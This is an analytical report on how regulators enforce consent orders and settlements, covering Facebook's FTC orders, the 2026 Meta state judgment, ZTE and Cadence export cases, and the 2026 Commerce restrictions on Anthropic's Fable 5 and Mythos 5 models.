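The FTC later alleged that Facebook generally did not screen developers before giving them access, but asked them to accept its terms and relied on punishing violations it learned of later. The agency said the punishment was inconsistent and often depended on whether Facebook profited from the developer. MoneyGram was similarly lenient with its large chains.

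Facebook learned of the misuse from a Guardian report in December 2015. It removed the app and asked those involved to certify that they had deleted the data. It did not tell the affected users at the time, according to CBS News. Removing the app could not bring back data that Kogan had already copied. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers is better placed because it can cut a customer off from further answers, although the customer keeps the earlier ones.

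In April 2014 Facebook announced that new apps could no longer collect friends' data and gave existing apps a year to adjust. The FTC alleged that some developers kept the access until June 2018. There is little sign that the order prompted the 2014 change. According to EPIC's timeline, the FTC did not charge Facebook with any violations between 2012 and 2018, despite numerous complaints. It opened an investigation in March 2018, after newspapers published a former Cambridge Analytica employee's account.

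### Why the assessor reported effective controls

The accounting firm PwC carried out the assessments. Its 2017 report covered February 12, 2015 to February 11, 2017 and concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were operating "with sufficient effectiveness". EPIC (2018) obtained a redacted copy and pointed out that PwC wrote it after the data on 87 million users had been taken.

Kogan collected most of the data in 2014, before the period that PwC's report covered, so the failure differs slightly from how critics often describe it. But the period did include the last months in which older apps could collect friends' data, and all of Facebook's response to the discovery of the misuse. According to CBS News, it is unclear whether Facebook told PwC about the misuse. PwC needed to know about it to judge whether Facebook controlled its developers, because it was the largest known case in which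 Facebook had not.

PwC's method made such an omission possible. Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*, explained that these reviews could take the form of an "attestation", in which management states that it has certain controls and that they work, and the assessor gives an opinion on that statement. If a company asserts that its staff review apps reported for misusing data, an assessor can confirm this by reading the policy and sampling some review files, without asking how many apps misused data without being reported or where the data went.

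The company can also choose the standard it is assessed against. According to the IAPP, an audit measures a company against criteria set in advance, whereas an assessment certifies that the company meets a standard it set for itself. The IAPP noted that PwC had appeared to concede this to the New York Times. The FTC blurred the difference by calling Facebook's assessments "privacy audits" in its 2012 letters. Gizmodo Australia quoted Pam Dixon of the World Privacy Forum, an advocacy group, criticizing FTC officials who call assessments audits.

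Facebook also chose and paid PwC. The FTC had to approve the choice, which guarded against an obviously unqualified firm, but PwC still depended on Facebook for its fee and for future work. Privacy consultant Bob Gellman warned the FTC in comments on its Uber order that an assessment can be worthless if the company has too much control over it. The IAPP reported that work by law professor Chris Hoofnagle confirmed this fear.

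Outsiders could not correct for these weaknesses because the public versions of the assessments were heavily redacted. The New York Times reported in November 2018 that PwC, in its first assessment in 2013, had found only "limited evidence" that Facebook checked whether certain phone makers followed its rules on data. PwC's overall opinion was still favourable, and the FTC had blacked out the passage about phone makers in the published report.

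FTC staff could read the full reports and had doubts about them. In emails that EPIC (2018) obtained, they noted that the 2015 assessment did not show how Facebook had dealt with the effect of its acquisitions on privacy, and they raised similar concerns about the 2017 assessment. But the agency brought no case until after the scandal, so better assessments would have helped only if the FTC had acted on them.

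Courthouse News reported that Gray, a privacy lawyer who had worked at the FTC, called the reviews "woefully inadequate". Her most drastic proposal was for the FTC to stop relying on companies' attestations. Failing that, she wanted it to tell assessors in detail what to cover, including how data moves through a company's systems and any violations of the order during the review period. Covering either would probably have led PwC to Kogan's app.

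### The 2019 settlement

On July 24, 2019, the Justice Department, acting for the FTC, sued Facebook and filed a settlement the same day. The complaint alleged that in December 2012, four months after the order became final, Facebook removed a notice from its main privacy page explaining that friends' apps could get users' information, but continued the sharing. The FTC also alleged that Facebook had used phone numbers supplied for account security to target advertising, as Twitter did.

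Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue and 23% of its profit. The FTC said this was almost twenty times the largest earlier privacy penalty in the world. Investors seem to have expected worse, since the share price rose the day newspapers reported the amount.

The new order replaced several of the general duties from 2012 with specific ones:

- **Developers:** Each developer must certify its compliance with Facebook's rules and justify its need for each type of data, or lose access. When Facebook punishes a developer, it may consider only the seriousness of the violation, the developer's conduct and history, and the law. The developer's commercial value must not count.
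- **Assessor:** The FTC can approve or remove the assessor. The assessor must gather, sample and test evidence independently and may not rely primarily on what management asserts. Facebook may not mislead the assessor.
- **Certification:** Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, and the compliance officers must separately certify every quarter that the privacy programme complies. A false certification exposes them personally to civil and criminal penalties.
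- **Board:** A committee of independent directors oversees privacy and hears from the assessor every quarter. Zuckerberg cannot dismiss its members alone, despite controlling most of the shareholder votes.
- **Incidents:** Facebook must report to the FTC within 30 days of discovering that the data of 500 or more users was compromised. Kogan's app, with 87 million people affected, would have met that threshold many times over.

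### The dissents and the majority's reply

The FTC approved the deal 3–2. Rohit Chopra, one of the two Democrats who voted against it, argued that the order did not address the cause of the violations. Facebook made money by collecting data and using it to target advertising, and the settlement put no general limit on either practice. Chopra also objected that it released Facebook from claims the FTC had not investigated and protected executives whom the agency had not properly questioned. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, the other dissenter, wanted to take Facebook and Zuckerberg to court.

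The three Republicans in the majority replied that the FTC would probably have got less by winning at trial. They doubted that any judge would have awarded $5 billion or imposed the new rules on the board and the chief executive. A lawsuit would also have taken years, during which Facebook could have kept operating under the old order. They added that Congress, not an enforcement agency, had to decide how companies in general could use personal data.

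The majority was probably right about what a court would have ordered, but its defense of the release was weaker. The release covered claims that investigators had not examined, so nobody outside the agency could tell what Facebook had gained from it.

Judge Timothy Kelly of the federal court in Washington approved the settlement in April 2020, calling the alleged violations "stunning". On April 27, the FTC changed its administrative order to match. This left Facebook with a court judgment imposing the penalty and an agency order setting out its privacy duties.

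### The 2023 proposal

On May 3, 2023, the FTC alleged that Facebook had violated the new order as well. In its *Commission Order to Show Cause*, the FTC proposed changes and told Meta to explain why the commission should not adopt them. In the FTC's view, the gaps and weaknesses the assessor had found in the privacy programme were broad enough to put the public at substantial risk.

This finding is the best evidence that the 2019 terms improved the checks. PwC had given Facebook a favourable opinion while developers were taking friends' data, but an assessor who had to test the controls directly did report faults. The finding also supports Chopra, because Facebook's controls had faults even after it paid $5 billion.

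One allegation again concerned developers' access to data. In 2018 Facebook had promised to cut off an app's access to a user's data if the user had not opened the app for 90 days, but some apps kept receiving the data until mid-2020. Facebook disclosed the fault itself that July and estimated that about 5,000 developers had benefited. ChoicePoint's monitoring tool and MoneyGram's fraud filter had also failed unnoticed. According to Security Magazine, the FTC also alleged that Meta had misled parents about whom children could contact through its Messenger Kids app.

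The FTC wanted to stop Meta from making money from the data of anyone under 18. Meta would also have had to hold back new products until the assessor confirmed in writing that its privacy programme fully complied. In an order about AI, a similar term could delay the release of a new model until an outside firm had confirmed that the developer's customer screening worked. This would give the developer a strong reason to fix faults quickly and the assessor a great deal of power over the developer's business.

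All three commissioners voted to start the proceeding, but one of them, Alvaro Bedoya, had doubts about the ban on using minors' data. MediaPost's *FTC Seeks To Prohibit Facebook From Harnessing Minors' Data* quoted his view that the agency must show a "nexus" between the original order, the later violations and the new terms. He also noted that the problems with Messenger Kids had been resolved before the 2020 order took effect. The law firm Kelley Drye objected in *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from “Monetizing” Minors’ Data* that the proposal would replace an order that was itself a modification of the 2012 one.

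Meta called the proposal a political stunt and tried to stop it in court. In November 2023, Judge Kelly ruled that he had no power over the FTC's proceeding. In March 2024, Judge Randolph Moss refused to pause the proceeding while Meta challenged its constitutionality, and Meta appealed, according to The Record. On April 1, Meta filed a 179-page response with the commission (Meta 2024).

In January 2025 the commissioners rejected Meta's argument that they could not modify a consent order without the company's agreement. The FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority* (2025) settled only that legal question and left open whether to adopt the proposed changes. In his *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), Ferguson agreed with the result but not with all of the reasoning. He became chairman ten days later.

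The commission does not appear to have ruled on the changes themselves, and Meta was still contesting its jurisdiction in November 2026. The agency could cancel Rytr's order without delay because Rytr agreed, but it has spent more than three and a half years trying to tighten Meta's order over the company's objections.

### The states' consent judgment

State attorneys general obtained new limits on Meta while the FTC's proposal was stalled. In October 2023 a group of states sued the company over the design of Facebook and Instagram, not over app developers. They alleged that Meta had built both services to encourage compulsive use by children and teenagers, misled the public about the harm and illegally collected data from children under 13.

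Meta disputed the claims but settled on August 26, 2026, after more than two years of negotiation and in the second week of a trial involving four of the states. The agreement covers 51 attorneys general, representing 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Meta will pay up to $17.1 billion, and Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). The $17.1 billion is spread over ten years, so it comes to at most about $1.7 billion a year, less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue of roughly $200 billion.

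Two announcements, the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) and the Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces Settlement with Big Tech Giant Meta* (2026), list the main changes for users under 18:

- a combined limit of two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram, with pauses after 15, 60 and 90 minutes of continuous use
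- a block on both services from midnight to 6 a.m.
- no notifications overnight or during school hours
- no visible counts of likes and no filters that imitate cosmetic surgery
- a feed that is not personalised, for those who choose it
- a system for reporting harmful content, with a duty to respond to 90% of reports within six hours

Maryland calls the daily limit a "hard cap", but California explains that a parent can lift both the limit and the night block. The time limits last five years.

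Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the federal court in northern California approved the judgment the same day the parties asked her to, according to MLex's *Meta settlement with US states over addictive algorithms gets judge's approval* (2026). In the Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026), the parties argued that the judgment was fair, reasonable, consistent with the law and negotiated at arm's length by experienced lawyers. Judge Kelly had taken nine months to approve the FTC's deal. Gonzalez Rogers had overseen the litigation from the start and already knew the evidence well.

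The judgment incorporates the settlement agreement, so the agreement's detailed terms are part of a court order and a breach can be contempt. The announcements do not mention a fixed fine for each violation, so a judge may have to set the penalty. The motion names only 29 states as plaintiffs. The others signed the settlement agreement, but it is less clear whether they can go to the same judge.

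### Which weaknesses the judgment repairs

The new judgment and the 2019 settlement address different parts of what went wrong under the 2012 order.

| Weakness in the 2012 order | 2019 settlement | 2026 judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor could rely on management's assertions | Assessor must test evidence directly | Auditor has "expansive access" and regularly assesses whether the features work |
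| Assessor answered mainly to the company | FTC can remove the assessor, who also reports to independent directors | Auditor can take concerns directly to the attorneys general |
| Facebook decided which controls were reasonable | Specific rules for developers and incidents | Numerical limits on hours of use and response times |
| Only the federal government could enforce it | No change | Many states can enforce it |
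| Public saw redacted reports | No general duty to publish | Announcements mention no public reports |

The most useful fix is probably that the new auditor must also assess whether the features work, whereas PwC could approve a privacy programme because it contained controls. The numerical limits make some of this easy, since anyone can open a test account with a teenager's birthday and see whether Instagram shuts down at midnight. But checking that Meta answers 90% of reports within six hours requires Meta's records, as does checking the calculations behind its housing-advertisement targets.

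Attorneys general from both parties can enforce the judgment, so it is also less exposed than the FTC's order to a change of government. The announcements do not explain who selects or pays the auditor, an issue that was one of the main objections to PwC.

The limits also depend on Meta knowing who is under 18. A 15-year-old whose account lists an adult's birthday avoids all of them unless Meta's age checks detect the false age. The settlement requires "robust" checks, but neither announcement gives a minimum accuracy.

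The judgment does little to limit third parties' access to data. According to Maryland's announcement, it also ends the states' remaining claims over Facebook's sharing of data with firms such as Cambridge Analytica. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) argued that more needed to be done about the data practices behind the harm. The developer rules in the FTC's order remain the main limit on what apps can collect.

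One term addresses the competitive pressure that undid Smith & Wesson's agreement. If other social media companies accept similar limits, Meta's daily limit falls to one hour and its night block lengthens to run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Meta (2026) publicly urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures, as a company would if it stood to lose teenagers to them.

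## ZTE: an export-control settlement that was broken

The FTC's attempt to tighten Meta's order has taken years. BIS, the US export-control agency, acted much faster against the Chinese telecoms company ZTE. On February 2, 2018, BIS asked ZTE to document some claims the company had made about a settlement. Ten weeks later, it cut ZTE off from American technology. BIS could act so quickly because ZTE had accepted the ban in advance.

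### How a suspended denial order works

A denial order bars a company from ordering, buying, using or reselling anything exported from the United States under US export rules, including software and technical knowledge. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order* imposed such a ban on ZTE and also forbade everyone else to export those items to ZTE, help it obtain them or service the ones it already had. Unlike an ordinary consent order, a denial order therefore binds every supplier subject to US law.

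BIS can suspend a denial order for a probationary period, just as it can suspend part of a fine, and it waives the ban at the end if the company has met the conditions. If the company breaks a condition, BIS only has to notify it and consider its reply before putting the ban into force.

A company's fear of the ban depends on what it buys from the United States. ZTE got 25 to 30 percent of its components from American suppliers, including Qualcomm and Intel, at a cost of about $2.6 billion a year, according to Fortune (2017).

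### The sales to Iran and the 2017 settlement

From at least 2010, ZTE bought American electronics through front companies and shipped them to Iran, which was under a US embargo. In 2011 its legal department wrote a memorandum on how to evade the export rules, and the chief executive approved it. ZTE won hundreds of millions of dollars in Iranian contracts through the scheme. Prosecutors also cited 283 shipments to North Korea.

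ZTE falsely told investigators that it had stopped shipping to Iran in March 2012, and its lawyers unknowingly repeated the lie. In early 2016, ZTE set up a team to destroy or alter records of its Iranian business after that date. Each member signed a secrecy agreement with a penalty of 1 million yuan (about $150,000) for breaking it.

BIS then put ZTE on the Entity List, a blacklist of buyers that exporters may not supply without a licence, but almost immediately gave it a temporary licence that lifted the restrictions, according to Iran Watch, a project that tracks Iran's weapons programmes.

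In March 2017 ZTE pleaded guilty to three felonies and settled with BIS and the Treasury. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2017) announced a combined penalty of $1.19 billion, a record for an export case. ZTE paid $892 million of it. BIS suspended the remaining $300 million for seven years, along with a seven-year denial order, on the condition that ZTE commit no further export violations, submit six audit reports and answer BIS's questions truthfully. A federal court in Texas put the company on probation for three years and appointed a monitor.

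### The false letters

ZTE broke the settlement by lying about how it had disciplined its staff, not by making another illegal shipment known to BIS. In November 2016, while still negotiating, it wrote to the government that it had punished or would punish employees involved in the Iranian sales. In July 2017, four months into its probation, it sent a second letter saying it had carried out the measures against nine of them. The two letters covered 39 people.

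In February 2018 BIS asked for the current job, pay and bonuses of everyone named. On March 6 ZTE's lawyers admitted on a conference call that the letters contained false statements. ZTE had not sent the promised reprimands, and it had paid all but one of the employees their 2016 bonuses, some of which it had said it would cut by 30 to 50 percent. It sent the reprimands that month.

ZTE told BIS that it would have been irrational to risk a ban that "would effectively destroy the Company" to avoid a few reprimands and bonus cuts. It asked for time to finish an internal investigation. BIS replied that ZTE had taken irrational risks throughout the case and that no investigation could make the letters true. It also reasoned that if paying $892 million had not made ZTE honest, paying another $300 million probably would not either. On April 15, BIS activated the denial order for the full seven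 years.

Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said that instead of reprimanding its staff and senior management, "ZTE rewarded them", according to EMSNow's *Secretary Ross Announces Activation of ZTE Denial Order*.

BIS punished ZTE for the July letter in less than nine months, while MoneyGram's breaches went unpunished for years. BIS did not need to prove its case in court, and ZTE had admitted the facts. BIS had also asked for pay records rather than another assurance.

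### A seven-year ban that lasted 89 days

The ban "crippled" ZTE, according to Fox Business' *China's ZTE exits probation after US court ruling*. On May 13, four weeks into the ban, President Trump tweeted that too many people in China had lost their jobs and that the Commerce Department had "been instructed to get it done!" (reproduced in Radical Compliance's *FAQs on ZTE's Compliance Settlement*). On June 7, ZTE signed a new agreement with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). ZTE paid, and BIS lifted the ban on July 13, according to the bureau's *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018).

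The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Superseding Settlement Agreement* (2018) was much stricter than the deal it replaced.

| Term | March 2017 | June 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Paid to BIS | $361 million | A further $1 billion |
| Held in reserve | $300 million, not collected in advance | $400 million in escrow at a US bank |
| Suspended ban | Seven years | Ten years |
| Audits | Six | Nine |
| Outside oversight | Court's monitor for three years | Also a coordinator chosen by BIS, for ten years |
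| Management | Termination of four officials | Both boards and all senior leaders replaced within 30 days |

The special compliance coordinator has more access than most of the outside overseers in earlier cases. BIS chooses the coordinator, and only BIS can remove them. ZTE pays for the coordinator and an expected staff of at least six, and must give them access to its records, systems and facilities. The coordinator reports equally to ZTE's leadership and to BIS, and ZTE may not hire anyone from the team for five years after the order ends. These compliance measures were the strictest BIS had ever obtained, according to the announcement in Benton Institute's *Commerce Sec Ross Announces $1.4 Billion ZTE Settlement*.

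ZTE also agreed to let US officials check where controlled items ended up, even inside China, and gave up any right to appeal if BIS activates the new ban. But ZTE may withhold documents that BIS requests as Chinese state secrets, though it must describe each one and ask Beijing for permission to release it.

Members of Congress attacked the deal, citing intelligence warnings that ZTE threatened national security, and the Senate prepared to vote on blocking it, The Express Tribune reported. In July the president persuaded lawmakers to back off, according to The Washington Times (2018).

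### What the two monitors found

In August 2018 the U.S. Department of Commerce (2018) announced that Roscoe Howard, a former federal prosecutor, would be the coordinator. Howard's reports go to ZTE and BIS, and neither appears to have published one. More is known about the work of the court's monitor, because Judge Ed Kinkeade described it when deciding whether to revoke ZTE's probation. He had already extended the probation from three years to five in October 2018 because of the false letters.

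The ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *United States of America v. ZTE Corporation* (2022), describes partial progress. ZTE had "virtually zero" compliance programme when the new leaders took over. By 2022 it had one in the parent company and every subsidiary it controlled, although the judge doubted how well they worked. Cooperation improved after the 2018 ban, then declined around March 2021. The monitor raised three concerns about compliance:

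- ZTE had not set up compliance programmes at all its subsidiaries and affiliates.
- It had not corrected inappropriate exports of controlled items.
- The computer systems meant to enforce the rules were untested or flawed.

The second concern bears most directly on whether the settlement kept technology from barred buyers, but nobody resolved it in public. The Justice Department told the judge that it was not in a position to prove these violations and that Howard should review them. Howard's reports are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the exports went to Iran, to another barred destination or somewhere harmless.

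The hearing dealt instead with visa fraud. Prosecutors said that the head of a ZTE laboratory in New Jersey had brought in Chinese scientists on visas that required them to work at the university Georgia Tech. Kinkeade, who only had to decide whether the allegation was more likely true than not, found it true. He noted that ZTE had kept paying for the scheme into 2019, months after it replaced its leaders. The case looks weaker now, because in April 2025 another judge dismissed the last charges against the Georgia Tech professor involved (Riggall, 2025, *Judge Ends 'China Initiative' Prosecution Of Ex-Ga. Tech Prof*).

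Judge Kinkeade summed up ZTE's record of compliance as "sometimes" but let the probation end. ZTE had already paid the maximum fine and served five years of probation, the normal maximum, and the law was unclear on whether a court could sentence a company again. He warned that a company in that position has little reason to cooperate and said ZTE's attitude in the final year had shown this.

In a letter, Senator Marco Rubio complained that the ruling rewarded ZTE with "relaxed oversight" and asked the government to put the company back on the Entity List or pursue new penalties (Rubio, 2022). He did not mention that Howard's term had six years left, or that BIS still had a suspended ban and $400 million to use against ZTE.

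### Cadence and the customer with a false name

Cadence Design Systems, an American company, supplied a barred buyer directly, unlike ZTE, which bought American products and passed them on to barred countries. Cadence is based in San Jose, California, and makes software and hardware for designing computer chips. On February 18, 2015, BIS added China's National University of Defense Technology to the Entity List because the university had used American parts to build supercomputers that BIS believed were used in work on nuclear explosions. That day, Cadence's export control officer told staff that sales to the university would now need a licence.

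Cadence's Chinese subsidiary kept selling to the university under the name Central South CAD Center. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* (2025), the customer database listed the centre's address as 54 Beiya Road, Changsha, which does not exist, while 54 Deya Road is on the university's campus. The order also says that staff wrote to the centre's employees at university email addresses and installed equipment on the campus, which one technician called a "military based campus".

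Some employees hid the connection. In May 2015 the head of sales in China told colleagues to use the customer's alias in English and the university's name only in Chinese characters, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*. Sales staff also earned commissions, which gave them a reason to keep the account open.

Headquarters missed warnings of its own. Finance staff had reviewed the centre's credit since 2011 but never obtained its accounts. In April 2020 a credit manager reported that there was "literally nothing" about the company in English, and a colleague had found nothing in Chinese. Cadence extended credit, citing the customer's payment history, and exported another $15.6 million to it. ChoicePoint had approved applicants with equally suspicious paperwork, but its employees had not invented the false details.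 At Cadence, some of the people who knew the customer best were helping to disguise it, so a check that relied on their database entries would have failed.

Cadence's US lawyers found the link in September 2020, after a change in the export rules led them to investigate customers more closely, and they stopped the sales. Cadence then transferred the centre's contracts, along with software and designs it had already supplied, to Phytium, a chip company that one employee described internally as "the same customer". The Bureau of Industry and Security found that Cadence had by then made 56 illegal sales and loans worth $45.3 million (*Cadence Design Systems to Pay $95 Million Penalty to BIS*, 2025).

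Gaps in Cadence's systems also let three blacklisted companies that it had cut off, including Huawei, continue downloading software at times between 2016 and 2021. Most of the downloads were useless without a licence key, which Cadence did not issue. Requiring a key to use software can therefore limit the damage when controls on access fail.

### What Cadence promised

In July 2025 Cadence admitted the violations and agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy. After the agencies credited payments against each other, it owed more than $140 million, about three times the value of the illegal sales and loans. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2025), it accepted three years of probation, a compliance programme that also covers affiliates, and yearly, normally confidential progress reports to prosecutors. Prosecutors alone decide whether Cadence has broken the agreement.

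Cadence's commitments to BIS are lighter. It must conduct two audits of its export controls, with reports due in March 2027 and March 2028, so BIS may not have received either yet. Radical Compliance's *Cadence Pays $140M on China Exports* noted that Cadence has no independent monitor. BIS's order contains no suspended ban, but Cadence could lose its export licences for a breach.

This leaves much of the checking to the company whose checks failed. Headquarters eventually found the problem and ended the sales itself, which supports leniency. But Cadence did not report the violations voluntarily, and prosecutors gave it only partial credit for cooperation because it had not readily handed over relevant messages or arranged interviews with some employees in China. The risk is greatest in the Chinese subsidiary, where staff hid the customer from the company's own compliance officers for years.

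### A penalty too severe to keep in force

The threat of a ban did not keep ZTE honest, but imposing the ban changed the company. Within three months, ZTE had paid $1 billion and accepted a coordinator. Kinkeade wrote that it "only cleaned up its act after getting caught again", and nothing in its record suggests that it would have done so voluntarily. The change in leadership was less complete than it appeared, because the departing executives had chosen their successors. The judge also gave the court's monitor much of the credit for later progress, so the ban cannot explain all of it.

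The threat may have failed in 2017 for two reasons. The people who wrote or approved the letters may have cared more about protecting colleagues than about a remote risk to the company. ZTE may also have doubted that the United States would follow through, since BIS had blacklisted it in 2016 and relented almost at once. No published evidence shows which mattered more, but the events of 2018 gave ZTE a further reason to expect relief.

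Defenders of the new deal can argue that the ban was meant to be lifted in exchange for concessions, since a ban gives a company a reason to pay and reform only if doing so can end it. The terms of June 2018 were also better for the government than those of 2017. However, the president announced that a deal was coming before ZTE had accepted those terms, and he gave lost Chinese jobs as the reason, not any change at ZTE. That must have weakened BIS's bargaining position, and it makes the new ten-year ban less credible.

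The government came under pressure to relent because the penalty was so large. Cutting off ZTE threatened its workers, its customers and American suppliers with $2.6 billion in annual sales, none of whom had lied to BIS. Prosecutors faced a similar problem with MoneyGram and extended its agreement instead of reviving the criminal charges. The government relented even though ZTE had admitted the breach, whereas the FTC set aside its order against Rytr because new commissioners thought the original case was wrong.

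BIS might have found a smaller penalty easier to sustain. It could have activated the ban for any period up to seven years, but it chose the maximum. A fixed two-month ban would have been shorter than the one ZTE served, and BIS could have kept control of when it ended. The 2018 agreement offers another option, since BIS can take all or part of the $400 million in escrow by sending the bank an order, without closing the company. In June 2026, BIS acted against the AI models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and it again ended a restriction after the developer made commitments.

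## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: access restored in return for commitments

The United States could punish ZTE, a foreign buyer, by cutting off its American suppliers. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used the same export rules against an American seller, Anthropic. It restricted access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then lifted the restrictions 18 days later after Anthropic made several commitments. The arrangement is the nearest thing so far to a negotiated limit on who may use a frontier model, though it was not a consent order.

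### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both run on the same underlying model, which can find and exploit weaknesses in software better than almost any human expert, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anyone could use Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and even before the government imposed restrictions, Anthropic supplied it only to a small group of partners for defensive work, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

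On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence to give either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for a breach, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Officials acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards.

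Americans could still lawfully use both models. But the ban took effect at once, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone within hours. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein called the practical effect a "global kill switch" in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

Anthropic's staff then met officials almost daily. On June 26 Lutnick let the company supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reports that the list had more than 100 organisations, including major companies and government agencies. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30.

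| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | The public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| June 12 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 | No customers | More than 100 approved US organisations |
| July 1 | The public, worldwide | Approved US organisations, with talks about adding others |

### Why Anthropic could not block foreigners alone

The ban also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. The export rules exempt lawful permanent residents, so an engineer with permanent residency could have used Fable 5 while a colleague in the same office on a temporary work visa could not.

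Business customers made the problem harder because Anthropic would see which company's account sent a request, but not the citizenship of the person whose input prompted it. A sales platform, for example, might pass an employee's notes to Fable 5 without the employee knowing. The law firm Greenberg Traurig told companies in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) to look for every internal tool or automated agent that might send requests to the models.

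Lutnick's letter of June 26 avoided this difficulty by approving organisations instead of individuals. Approved organisations could let their foreign employees use Mythos 5, and Anthropic's foreign employees also regained access. A seller can check the identity of 100 organisations much more easily than the citizenship of millions of users.

### How one letter could impose a licence

BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, can notify a single company that a particular export now needs a licence, using what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that normally precede a new rule. BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

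Lutnick relied on a rule that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. BIS reviews applications under this rule with a "presumption of denial", so the requirement works almost like a ban. Lutnick also cited a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to control emerging technologies. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power.

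The legal basis was weak in two respects. The rule covers a short list of countries, but Lutnick barred every foreign national, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible. It is also doubtful that using an AI model remotely counts as an export. The rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, but a Fable 5 user receives only answers to questions, not the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and has said that potential access to a technology does not by itself release it.

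Commerce could reply that a determined user can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this with reverse engineering. With enough work, a programmer can reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet giving that version to a foreigner inside the United States does not count as an export.

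Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government. He thought some of the model's answers might themselves be controlled technology, for example if they contained information needed to build cyberattack tools. But that theory would support a ban on all foreign use only if the model's safeguards could not stop such answers, which Anthropic disputed. Rozenshtein also noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, because the existing rules had not traditionally covered it.

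Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the notice procedure that Congress requires before the department controls an emerging technology, whether other models had the same capability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restrictions lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). On June 23 a legal technology company, Legion Legaltech, sued the government over the ban. Commerce lifted the ban a week later, which probably left the court little to decide.

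A consent order could have avoided some of this uncertainty, because its terms can go beyond what a court could impose. Anthropic could have accepted a limit on Mythos 5's customers that Commerce might not have had the power to order, and both sides would have had terms that a judge could enforce.

### What Anthropic promised

The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the flaw in the safeguards was. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, called it grave and said Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. He said the company had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow and exposed only capabilities that weaker public models already had. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

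Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter, which it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also stopped harmless requests more often. The company said researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

Lutnick and Anthropic each described the wider commitments on June 30. Reporters quoted Lutnick's version from the letter, and Anthropic published its own. The two versions overlap but are not the same.

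| Subject | Lutnick's letter, as reporters quoted it | Anthropic's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Security risks | Detect and address them proactively | Investigate significant flaws and misuse quickly, and share new safeguards for testing |
| Reports to the government | "Any malicious activity" | Significant flaws and patterns of misuse, plus threat reports before publication |
| New models | Work with the government on protocols, standards and releases | Early government access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security |
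| Research | Not in the quoted passages | Staff and computing power for joint work |
| Rest of the industry | Not in the quoted passages | Work towards a shared voluntary standard |
| Failure to comply | Commerce may reimpose the licence | Not mentioned |

The differences could matter in a dispute. A service with hundreds of millions of users will have petty fraud every day, which is malicious activity but hardly a significant pattern of misuse. Lutnick's mention of "releases" could also imply that the government has a say in when Anthropic launches a model, whereas Anthropic promised only that officials could test models beforehand.

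Neither version specifies who may use the models. Customers were restricted by the licence requirement and the list of June 26, and the letter of June 30 ended the licence requirement for both models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*. Yet Anthropic announced the same day that it had restored Mythos 5 to the approved US organisations and was still coordinating with the government on access for its other partners. Officials therefore seem to have kept approving customers in practice after Anthropic no longer needed a licence.

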